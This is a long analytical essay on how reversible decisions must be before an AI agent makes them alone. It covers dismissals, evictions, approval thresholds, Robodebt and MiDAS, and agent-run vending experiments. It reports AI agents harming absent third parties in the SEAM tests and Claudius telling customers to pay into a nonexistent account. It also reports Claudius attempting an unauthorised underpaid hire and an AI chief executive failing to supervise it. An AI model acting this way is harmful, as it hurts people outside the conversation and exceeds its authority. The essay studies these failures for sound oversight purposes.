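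Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone cleared the forest, as Hanemann (1985) later spelled out in *Quasi-Option Value*. In workplaces, however, acting early often prevents the employer from getting the information. Dismissing a worker sends away the person most likely to have an explanation and ends the shifts that might have shown whether the suspicion was right, so the employer may never discover a mistake.

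The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Dismissal is nearly reversible for the firm but far from reversible for an innocent worker, who bears most of the loss of 3,000. If the employer bears only 500 of it, say the cost of finding a replacement, then dismissing now is worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 500 = 700 to the employer, while waiting is still worth 650. An employer who looks only at the firm's accounts will therefore dismiss at once, as will an agent instructed to maximise profit, with no error in the arithmetic.

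*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how agents treat people who are absent from the conversation. It tested agents on ordinary office tasks in which the last, irreversible click would harm a third party. In one, a colleague asks for a spa booking for a client. The spa's page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and the client's record shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water that hot. General-purpose models from several Chinese developers confirmed such bookings in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22%.

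Claude and GPT models confirmed the harmful step in at most 3.6% of runs, though three of the five versions tested did so partly by leaving much of the harmless work undone. So the better agents can take an absent person into account, but an employer who picks a cheaper agent may get one that reads about the worker's circumstances and confirms the harmful step anyway.

### The restorable share

The example assumed that nobody can repair any part of a wrongful dismissal. In practice some repair is usually possible, and *r*, the restorable share, stands for the fraction of the harm that someone can later make good. It runs from 0, where nothing comes back, to 1, where everything does. Dismissing now is then worth

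800 − 600 × (1 − *r*) = 200 + 600*r*.

At *r* = 0.75 this equals the 650 from waiting. If more than three quarters of the harm is restorable, the employer should dismiss at once and correct any mistakes afterwards. If less is restorable, the employer should investigate first.

The formula makes haste look better than it is, for two reasons. First, an error can't be repaired until somebody notices it. If only half of all wrongful dismissals come to light, the share restored on average is at most 0.5, however good the repair. Second, repairs impose losses of their own. Giving a worker the job back may remove much of the harm, but paying compensation mostly moves the loss from the worker to the employer. That matters a great deal to the worker and gives the employer a reason to be careful next time, but it doesn't reduce the total loss.

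Everyday money decisions often have a high *r*. A shop that returns unwanted stock for a 15% fee recovers 0.85 of the price, and the owner can see the mistake on the shelves. The loss is also only money, so money from any source can replace it.

### When the job comes back

Automated systems removed Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in the United States, from his workplace. He got his job back, but his case shows what a reversal can leave out. HRM Online recounts it from his blog post. One morning his card no longer opened the door. The next day he couldn't enter the car park, then his accounts closed one after another, and his recruiter rang to ask whether he was all right because she had received an email about his termination. His manager hadn't heard of it and told him to come in as usual. He did, and after lunch two security guards arrived to escort him out.

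No one at the company wanted this, but each automatic order triggered the next. *HAL has entered the building* quotes Diallo as writing that there was no way to turn his key card back on or stop the process. The company had to rehire him as a new employee, with new paperwork, bank details and a key card sent by courier. He lost three weeks' pay. His manager supported him, but other colleagues became distant after seeing guards lead him out "like a thief", and he soon left for another job.

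His case fails two of Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements. The company knew exactly what his position had been, but neither his manager nor the director had the power to restore it. By the time somebody could, his colleagues had seen him leave under guard. Back pay could have covered the three weeks, but it's hard to say what would have made his colleagues forget. This case was also unusually favourable because everyone agreed from the start that the dismissal was a mistake.

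Getting a job back is easier when the worker has not been accused of anything and the employer needs people. Syndio, an American company, cut the job of Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist, in May 2026 and rehired him in August, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody had accused him of anything, and the company needed people because several of his former colleagues had resigned. Even so, he came back by applying for a new post, which depended on a vacancy nobody had planned.

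Workers who win a legal case against their employer rarely get their old job back and keep it. In Britain, tribunals can order an employer to take back an unfairly dismissed worker, but do so in well under 1% of the cases that workers win. In *Promises to Keep* (1983), the legal scholar Paul Weiler collected American figures on workers dismissed for union activity. Only about 40% of those with a right to return took their jobs back, and nearly 80% of those who did had left within a year or two. That leaves about one in 12 still in the job. The figures are old, and an employer who has just fought a union is an especially bad one to go back to. Still, winning reinstatement on appeal restores much less than it appears to.

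### What people lose with a job

Most people who lose a job find another one, but they can still earn less for years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with a firm and left when it was shrinking. Five years after leaving, they were still earning less than similar workers who had kept their jobs, and the yearly gap was about 25% of their former earnings. For someone who had earned $60,000, that is $15,000 a year, so an award of a full year's pay would cover only four years of that loss.

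Part of the loss is specific to the old job. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) studied people who lost long-held jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession. It traced more than half of the fall in their hourly pay to the loss of a good match between a particular worker and a particular employer, which a new job at a firm that pays its workers equally well does not replace.

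Money can't undo some of the harm of losing a job. Sullivan and von Wachter linked Pennsylvania earnings records to deaths in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009). In the year after a mass layoff, men who had spent many years at their employer died at a rate 50% to 100% higher than they otherwise would have. The increase shrank quickly but was still about 10% to 15% twenty years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose a year to a year and a half of life expectancy.

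These studies all concern mass layoffs, which make the effect of losing a job easier to isolate. When a plant lays off a third of its staff, the workers' own conduct explains little about who goes, so researchers can attribute what happens to them afterward to the job loss. People dismissed for cause may differ from their colleagues in ways that would have lowered their earnings anyway.

The results could therefore understate the harm of a wrongful dismissal, because other employers read a dismissal as a bad sign. *Layoffs and Lemons* (Gibbons and Katz, 1991) found that workers whom their employer chose to lay off fared worse afterwards than those whose whole plant had closed, and a dismissal for misconduct is presumably a worse sign still. The results could also overstate the harm, because someone with a few weeks in a shop has much less to lose than a steelworker with 15 years' service.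 The worker Luna managed had worked 23 shifts, and a reference that mentions lateness is probably a bigger worry for them than losing an unusually good match with an employer.

### What people lose with a home

Evidence on evictions can be better, because American courts decide them and some courts assign cases to judges at random. *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) uses records from New York City and from Cook County, which includes Chicago. Tenants who end up in court already have falling earnings and rising hospital visits, so simply comparing them with other tenants would attribute earlier problems to the eviction. But some judges order eviction more readily than others, and tenants assigned to strict judges are otherwise much like those assigned to lenient ones. Any later difference between the two groups is therefore very likely an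 effect of the eviction orders.

An eviction order raised the chance of a stay in a homeless shelter in the following year by about three percentage points, from a base of about 1%. It also reduced earnings by roughly 7% within the first two years and increased hospital visits. Debts stayed higher and credit scores lower beyond those two years. The effect on earnings is smaller than in the Pennsylvania study, but these households were already poor, and earning more later can't undo a family's time in a shelter.

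The results apply to cases on which judges might disagree. They are less informative about tenants whom every judge would evict or none would. A court case alone often hurts tenants in the United States, but the results don't measure that harm, because the tenants who kept their homes had been to court too.

Companies that screen tenants for landlords collect eviction filings, and federal law generally lets them report a filing for seven years, even if the landlord withdrew it or lost. California protects many tenants by keeping these records closed unless the landlord wins within 60 days, but other states give tenants less protection. An agent that manages flats might file against a tenant on Monday because a payment is missing, find the payment on Tuesday and withdraw the case. The landlord loses a filing fee, but the tenant may have trouble renting for years because outsiders have already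 copied the record, which means the third of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements is not met.

A lost home is at least as hard to win back as a lost job, because the landlord lets the empty flat to somebody else. If a court found the mistake six months later, it would have to choose between the family that lost the home and the family now living there.

### Cases that fit badly

Premise 1 therefore looks right for typical decisions. An agent's mistakes with stock orders, prices and refunds can mostly be fixed with money, while dismissals and evictions cause losses that money can't repair. But a decision's label is a poor guide to how much of its harm can be undone.

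When an agent pays a false invoice, the fraudster may empty the receiving account within the hour, so *r*, the restorable share, can be close to 0 for a money decision. The law also affects *r*. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people and very small firms whom a fraudster tricks into making a transfer, up to £85,000. Regulators wrote that rule with deceived humans in mind, and a shop whose agent was tricked might have a harder time claiming. But the rule shows that a government can raise *r* by requiring someone to reimburse the victim.

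Pensions involve both livelihood decisions and money decisions. If an agent at a pension office stops a payment by mistake, it has made a livelihood decision. The office can pay the arrears, and a pensioner with savings may end up no worse off, but one without savings may have missed the rent by then, so *r* falls with every week the mistake lasts. If an agent that invests for a pension fund loses the members' savings, it has made a money decision, and this mistake is plainly worse because a member aged 70 has no working years left to make up the loss.

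Suspension on full pay, by contrast, resembles the start of a dismissal, but the worker keeps both job and wages, and the employer can end it with a phone call. It also lets an employer wait the month described in the example above. Colleagues still notice, as they did with Diallo, so *r* is below 1, but it is much higher than for a dismissal. If an agent wrongly suspends somebody, a human can mostly correct the mistake.

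Each rejected job application does little harm, because the applicant loses a chance and not a job, but hardly any of that harm can be undone, because nobody ever learns that the rejected candidate would have been good. The harm also adds up if many employers use the same software. *From Hire to Fire* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over 40 sued a company that supplies recruitment software. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability after applying for more than 100 jobs through its systems and being rejected every time. Whether or not he is right, measuring the harm one rejection at a time would miss most of the damage, as with the hundred vases.

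### An agent that bankrupts the shop

A more serious objection to dividing decisions this way is that an agent can end every job in a business by managing it so badly that it closes, even if nobody has judged the staff. Luna's remaining colleague in San Francisco could lose their job this way.

A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a shop has ten staff and an agent whose spending has a 2% chance each year of bankrupting it. On average, that agent destroys 0.2 jobs a year. A second agent that dismisses one person a year, and is wrong one time in five, also wrongly ends 0.2 jobs a year on average. People who trust the first agent because it "only" handles money overlook the risk to jobs. The evidence on job loss fits the first agent better, since Jacobson and colleagues studied people who lost their jobs because a business was failing.

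The two agents differ in how easily somebody can stop them. A wrongful dismissal comes without warning, but most shops lose money gradually, and the owner can watch it happen. Andon Labs could have taken back Luna's corporate card at any point while the balance was falling. An owner can also cap the losses beforehand, so that the risk is a bad year rather than bankruptcy.

That answer works only for losses that come in small amounts. If an agent can sign a ten-year lease or borrow against the premises, one decision may ruin the business before the owner sees any balance fall. So "ordinary" in premise 1 has to mean small relative to the business and within a limit that somebody enforces. A money decision beyond that limit needs the same caution as a dismissal, because it puts the same jobs at risk.

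### When leaving things alone does the damage

Everything so far favours waiting, assuming a month's delay costs 150 and does nobody much harm. That may be true when a worker is suspected of theft, but it is false when the worker is suspected of harassing colleagues.

Another month of harassment would do some harm, *h*, but only if the accusation is true, which has a chance of 0.8. Waiting is therefore now worth 650 − 0.8*h*. If *h* is more than about 560, dismissing at once is better, even with a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The harm to the colleagues may also be as permanent as a wrongful dismissal, because some of them will resign and suffer the losses of a job that nobody decided to take from them. The OECD's chapter describes the same difficulty with climate policy, where postponing an expensive commitment lets warming continue, which may also be irreversible.

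Measures from AI safety research can hide the harm caused by doing nothing. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing, so an agent that does nothing always gets a penalty of zero. That is sensible for a robot that might break a vase. But a manager who does nothing about a complaint would also get a penalty of zero, as would a landlord who leaves a violent tenant next door to a family.

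Suspending the accused worker on full pay often resolves the conflict, since it protects the colleagues during the month and the worker keeps their job and wages. Eviction has no equivalent interim step, because suspending a tenant would mean putting them out of their home.

These remedies work only if somebody raises the problem. Luna did not record most of a worker's late arrivals, and some opening hours were lost as a result. If an agent handled harassment complaints the same way, its employer could dismiss the harasser months later but could not undo what the victims had endured by then.

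## How much reliability a decision should require

Under premise 2, the harder a decision is to undo, the more reliable an agent must be to make it. That could require anything from a slightly better score to near certainty. A short calculation gives the reliability required for each decision.

### The approval threshold

Suppose an agent proposes an action and is right with probability *p*. A right action brings a gain *g* and a wrong one a loss *L*, so acting is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Doing nothing is worth zero. Acting is therefore better only if

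*p* > *L* / (*L* + *g*).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, the probability of being right above which the agent may act without a human's approval. The loss consists of the harm *H*, less the restorable share *r*, plus the cost *c* of undoing the decision:

*L* = (1 − *r*)*H* + *c*.

Suppose a shop's agent proposes a stock order. A mistaken order does 200 of harm, but the shop can recover 80% of that by returning the goods, which costs 10 in staff time. The loss is therefore 0.2 × 200 + 10 = 50. If a good order gains the shop 50, the threshold is 50/(50 + 50) = 0.50.

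Now suppose the agent is deciding whether to dismiss someone. A wrongful dismissal does 20,000 of harm, of which only a fraction *r* = 0.3 can be restored, and correcting it costs 1,000. The loss is 0.7 × 20,000 + 1,000 = 15,000. If a justified dismissal gains 1,500, the threshold is 15,000/16,500, or about 0.91. These numbers are invented, but the low *r* fits the evidence on what people lose when they lose a job.

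The agent needs to get more than one stock order right for every one it gets wrong, but more than ten dismissals right for every wrongful one.

Premise 2 holds in this model as long as the other inputs stay the same. If 0.9 of the harm of a wrongful dismissal could be undone, the threshold for dismissal would fall to 0.67, and if the shop could not return any stock, the threshold for ordering it would rise to 0.81. But the threshold also depends on three inputs besides *r*. Dismissing someone who is harassing colleagues might bring a gain of 30,000, which would put the threshold at 0.33 even though the dismissal is no easier to undo.

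The model also helps show whether the premise requires a higher rate of correct decisions or firmer proof of the same rate. Suppose an employer thinks an agent is equally likely to get 99% or 85% of dismissals right. The average, 92%, is just above the threshold, and the expected gain is 180 per dismissal. But the better agent would gain 1,335 per dismissal and the worse one would lose 975. If the employer could find out which it had, and use the agent only if it was the better one, the expected gain would rise to about 670. For stock orders, finding out would add nothing, because both agents are far above the 50% threshold. So a decision that is hard to undo can require both a higher rate and firmer proof.

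### When there is somebody to ask

An agent can usually ask a human instead of acting or doing nothing. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice agents, works out the threshold for when it should ask. The paper adapts Chow's rule, under which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is too low given how serious an error would be.

If a reviewer costs *k* and never makes mistakes, the dismissal agent should act alone only when its expected loss from error, (1 − *p*)*L*, is smaller than *k*. If a review costs 300, the threshold for acting alone rises from 0.91 to 0.98. In this example, a review of a dismissal can be worth up to about 1,360, and a review of a stock order at most 25. Real reviewers do make mistakes, and *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* finds that less reliable answers lower the threshold, though it stays close to 1 for costly actions.

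How sure an agent should be before acting alone depends heavily on how burdensome it is to ask a human. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that can repair a fault on its own diagnosis or put one question to a human, who answers correctly 80% of the time. When the penalty for asking rises from 1 to 6, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.82 to 0.24, and at 10 the robot should never ask. By the same reasoning, an employer with an overworked personnel department should let its agent act on weaker evidence. That is sound if the department's time is worth more than the harm it prevents, but the employer may simply have hired too few people.

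*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that mistakes spread because later actions rely on earlier ones that nobody checked. In its example, humans should review about a fifth of an agent's actions when the expected harm per action is around a third of the cost of reviewing it. They should review almost all actions when the harm is 80% of the cost, and the agent should take no action without review once the harm exceeds the cost.

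Engineers often use a blunter rule. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent hands a decision to a human if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a limit. Even an agent that is 99.9% sure may not take an irreversible action alone, which protects workers from overconfident agents. But the guide also counts purchases and emails as irreversible, so buying a box of candles needs human approval just as firing someone does. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) is more flexible and requires only that the probability threshold never fall as actions become more severe. Using the same threshold for every action would meet that condition, so the condition is too weak to express premise 2.

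### Whose losses count

The threshold of 0.91 is based on everyone's losses. An employer that counts only its own might put the loss from a wrongful dismissal at 1,000. Its threshold would then be 1,000/2,500, or 0.40, so it would let the agent dismiss some people who are probably innocent.

At *p* = 0.6, for instance, a dismissal is worth 0.6 × 1,500 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 500 to the employer. If we count everybody's losses, it is worth 900 − 6,000 = −5,100. Whoever sets the threshold usually bears little of the harm, which is a bigger problem than any error in estimating *r*.

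Compensation can close the gap. If every wrongly dismissed worker recovered the remaining 14,000 from the employer, the employer's threshold would also be 0.91. If only one in ten did, the employer would expect to lose 2,400 per wrongful dismissal and would set the threshold at about 0.62.

### Human managers make mistakes too

Supporters of parity with humans have a good reply to this. The threshold is based on comparing a dismissal with leaving the worker alone, but if the agent doesn't decide, a manager will. Suppose managers are right in 85% of dismissals and an agent in 90%. Neither reaches 91%, yet replacing the managers would prevent five wrongful dismissals in every hundred. An employer who rejects the agent for missing the threshold but keeps the managers is holding only the agent to that standard.

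Managers do get some dismissals wrong. In the last quarter of 2025, the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair. It received 4,841 claims in the same quarter. Most claims end before anyone rules on the dismissal, often in a settlement, and many dismissed workers never claim, so these rulings don't show what share of all Australian dismissals are unfair.

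Decisions by benefits officials fare no better on appeal. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), British tribunals ruled for the claimant in 60% of the benefit appeals they heard between April and June 2026, and in 67% of those about the main disability benefit. People who expect to lose mostly don't appeal, so the error rate across all decisions is surely lower. Neither country's figures give the share of all decisions that are wrong, which is the number an agent would have to match.

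Human bias is also well documented, at least in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found racial discrimination based on applicants' names. But its own analysis found racial disparities in automated screening, even though the software assessed people by how they played online games and the vendor had tried to remove the disparities.

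Agents therefore should not have to be perfect, since human managers make mistakes too. Nor should they have to meet a fixed threshold of 0.91 when somebody must decide and the manager is less reliable than the agent. However, the example compares average error rates, and two deciders with the same average can do very different amounts of damage.

### One mistake repeated everywhere

A thousand managers who each get one dismissal in ten wrong might do so for different reasons. One might misread a sick note, and another might dislike a cashier. A single agent doing all their work with the same error rate might make its errors for one reason, such as misreading the clock when a shift runs past midnight. It would then wrongly dismiss night workers at every firm that used it, and a night worker who found another job might lose that one in the same way.

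Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by software from one vendor, pymetrics. The software advised against 42% of applications on average. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, which is more than chance would produce. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely, it took 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

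Some of those people may simply have suited none of the jobs they chose. But the simulation also ran every applicant through every model, and each applicant would have been recommended for something. Part of the explanation is mundane: pymetrics stored the game results and used them again for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad afternoon could follow somebody from firm to firm. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, who sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, the rejections fitted employers deciding independently. (Managers can share prejudices, so human errors are not always independent either.)

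Buying agents from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across companies. Those models are old by now, but if that tendency has continued, today's better models would make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of them would be the same. The replays of Luna's hiring decision fit this, since all 21 runs, across seven models, recommended the same doubtful candidate.

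Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. This is less alarming than it sounds, because all 20 firms were filling the same job and perfect rankings would have left the same 75% without an interview. Agreement on *wrong* answers is more worrying, and the multiple-choice test measures it more directly.

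Shared mistakes are also harder to repair. At the end of June 2026, British employment tribunals had 537,000 open claims, most of them in groups against the same employer. They had closed about 10,000 in the previous three months. If an agent wrongly dismissed 50,000 people in a week, most would wait years for a hearing, and *r* would fall for all of them.

One argument for automation is that a shared mistake is easier to fix, because one correction reaches every employer at once, while managers have to be corrected individually. Researchers can also rerun software on old cases, as Bommasani and colleagues did, which is impossible with a manager. Both advantages depend on somebody first finding the mistake, which took years in Michigan and Australia.

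### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the fraud allegations made between October 2013 and August 2015 concerned 49,910 people.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which someone had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. In 40,195 of them the computer had decided alone, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589 the computer had started the case and then passed it to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. It set about refunding more than $20.8 million. (The figure of 93% that often appears in accounts of MiDAS comes from an earlier review of only some cases, which Michigan Public's *State review*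 (2016) reported.)

In most of the reversed cases, the agency thought it had paid the person too much but found no intent to defraud. The original decisions were still serious errors, because the penalty was for fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency made many of the mistakes by averaging wages over a whole quarter. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports 6,872 reversals by May of that year, 72% of them in cases where the agency had averaged wages this way. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks on benefits.

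Appeals settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, so an agency that waited for complaints would have left most of its mistakes uncorrected.

Both sides of the argument about human baselines can use these figures. The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator was involved, which suggests that people caught some of the errors. But 44% of those cases were still reversed, which is a terrible rate for humans as well. The comparison is also weak, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random.

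If the reversals are roughly right, the probability *p* that one of the computer's fraud findings was correct was about 0.15. At that level, making a finding is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong one is less than about 18% of the benefit from a right one. The harm to the people accused was clearly greater than that, but the agency may still have considered the findings worthwhile when so few people appealed.

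Claimants sued in 2015, alleging that the state had falsely accused them of unemployment fraud and taken their property without due process (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022). A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The claimants' lawyers put the number of people sharing it at just over 3,000 (Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*), a small part of the 49,910.

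### Robodebt

In July 2015, shortly before Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings, Australia began to average incomes too, on a much larger scale. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains why this failed for people with casual or seasonal work. Someone who earns A$26,000 in half a year, then loses the job and truthfully reports no income for the other half, would seem to have hidden A$13,000, because averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year.

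People then had to explain the difference, and if they couldn't, the government declared a debt. It took repayments out of benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. By November 2019 it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

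In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission also called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. An outsider who saw Robodebt's averaging rule would probably have spotted the problem within minutes.

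Robodebt also failed financially. The government expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, cited the inquiry's estimate that the scheme had made a net loss of about A$565 million.

That was before the latest settlement, a further A$548.5 million that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. Of this, A$475 million is compensation and the rest is legal and administrative costs. The government had already promised to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected, and it paid another A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. SBS reports that about 125,000 claimants have registered. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 to go out by March 2027 and individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, almost nine years after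 the scheme ended.

MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules and were not AI agents. They could not read a payslip, call an employer or investigate why a fruit picker had no income in winter. A current agent could do all of this and might well have avoided the averaging mistake. People were also to blame for how long Robodebt lasted, because the government kept it going despite legal advice and repeated tribunal decisions against averaging.

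A single mistake reached tens or hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stopped it, because each extra accusation cost the state almost nothing. The accused had to prove the computer wrong, which often required old records they no longer had. An AI agent that thousands of employers use would write more convincing letters, and it could spread a subtler mistake just as widely.

### What the formula leaves out

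An average can hide unfairness. Suppose an agent is right about 95% of dismissals for nine tenths of the staff and 65% for the remaining tenth, perhaps workers with a disability that affects their attendance. Its overall accuracy is 92%, above the 91% threshold, but its accuracy for the minority is far below it. Bommasani and colleagues found a similar problem in hiring software. Across all applications, the software recommended Black applicants about 90% as often as white ones. American guidelines treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination, so the software passed overall. But when the same test was applied to each position separately, more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications had gone to positions that failed it.

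The formula also gives poorer people less protection. If a worker earns half as much, and so loses half as much money, *H* falls to 10,000 and the threshold drops from 0.91 to 0.84. An employer following the formula would dismiss a cleaner on weaker evidence than an accountant, although the cleaner probably has less saved.

Some harms have no sensible monetary value, but anyone who sets *H* still has to put a figure on them. The 2026 Robodebt settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, where the debt had materially contributed to the death. The judge wrote of suffering "for which no monetary compensation could ever be adequate", but the settlement still caps compensation for psychiatric illness at A$50,000. Setting *H* very high would stop human managers, as well as AI agents, from dismissing anybody.

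The formula also leaves out whether the worker consented to having an agent decide. An employer could ask for consent in the contract, but a worker who needs the wage can hardly refuse.

Those who would never let an agent decide think that letting it do so wrongs people even when its decision is correct. The formula can include that as an extra harm *d*, which occurs every time an agent makes the decision. The threshold becomes (*L* + *d*)/(*L* + *g*). In the dismissal example, a *d* of 500 raises it from 0.91 to 0.94. Once *d* reaches 1,500, the whole gain from a justified dismissal, the threshold is 1 and no agent can pass. Supporters of "never" would probably refuse to put a number on *d*, but it would have to be roughly this large to justify their position.

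## How reliably agents manage money

If a shop can return most unwanted stock, its ordering agent only has to be right a little more than half the time. By that low standard, premise 3, that agents are not yet reliable with money, is probably already false. But agents that have run simulated vending machines, an office fridge and small online businesses since early 2025 have had mixed results, ranging from a thirtyfold return to $12,431 in invoices for work that nobody did.

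### One decision and a hundred

If an agent gets 99% of its decisions right and its errors are independent, its chance of making 100 decisions without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to be right about 99.95% of the time. Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, so it reaches 100 within a few days.

Errors tend to cluster. An agent with the wrong cost for a can of cola will misprice every can until somebody notices. So the stretches without errors are longer than the formula predicts, and the stretches with errors contain more of them.

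Researchers can measure an agent's consistency by repeating each task and counting how many it completes every time. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks, three times each. It passed 58 of the 63 runs, or 92%, and solved 20 tasks at least once, so it must have solved 18 or 19 tasks (86% to 90%) every time. If each run had an independent 92% chance of passing, that figure would have been about 78%. It was higher because one task accounted for three of the five failures. When failures are concentrated like this, an owner can find out which tasks the agent fails and give them to somebody else.

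A popular measure of AI progress is much less useful for judging dependability. METR, an independent evaluator, tracks AI models' "time horizon", the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent given ten independent tasks of that length has a one in 1,024 chance of completing them all. If an agent had an eight-hour horizon and were equally likely to go wrong in any minute of a task, it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

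Few tests of agents measure consistency. The newsletter *Capability Peaks, Infrastructure Builds* (Agent Community, 2026) describes a review of 15 major benchmarks, 13 of which recorded only whether the agent completed the task. None scored safety or tracked cost. Letting an agent run a business for months is a better test of consistency, because one terrible week can wipe out the gains from several good ones.

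### Claudius and the office fridge

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, where they ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each step was easy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

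In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job with real snacks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small fridge with a self-checkout in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

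Customers could talk Claudius into almost any discount. One employee questioned the staff discount because 99% of the shop's customers were staff. Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report under the same name, describes what happened when the companies brought in newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, collect payment before ordering and set itself reminders. Loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most effective changes was a dull one: Claudius had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. (Extra equipment doesn't always help. Agent Community mentions 307 confirmed cases in which adding skills made agents worse.)

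Anthropic also installed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, which is a reason to doubt that one agent can safely supervise another.

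Some of the improvement came from people. Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a human before each purchase. Staff also stopped it from signing a contract that would have broken a 1958 American law against trading onion futures. When Claudius was negotiating to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, another employee had to point out that it had no authority to make the hire.

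Anthropic's employees tired of tricking Claudius, so the company handed it to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Futurism reports that one agent ran the kiosk there and another acted as chief executive, and that they started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. According to Slashdot, reporters manipulated the machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

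This test was harsher than ordinary trade, because few customers try persistently to ruin a vending machine business. But the office business was profitable partly because colleagues had stopped trying to ruin it. An agent that deals with the public will eventually meet someone who does try, and its average results with ordinary customers won't predict how it will handle that person.

### A simulated year

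Andon Labs then used its experience with real machines to build a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It pays $2 a day for its spot, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

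In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

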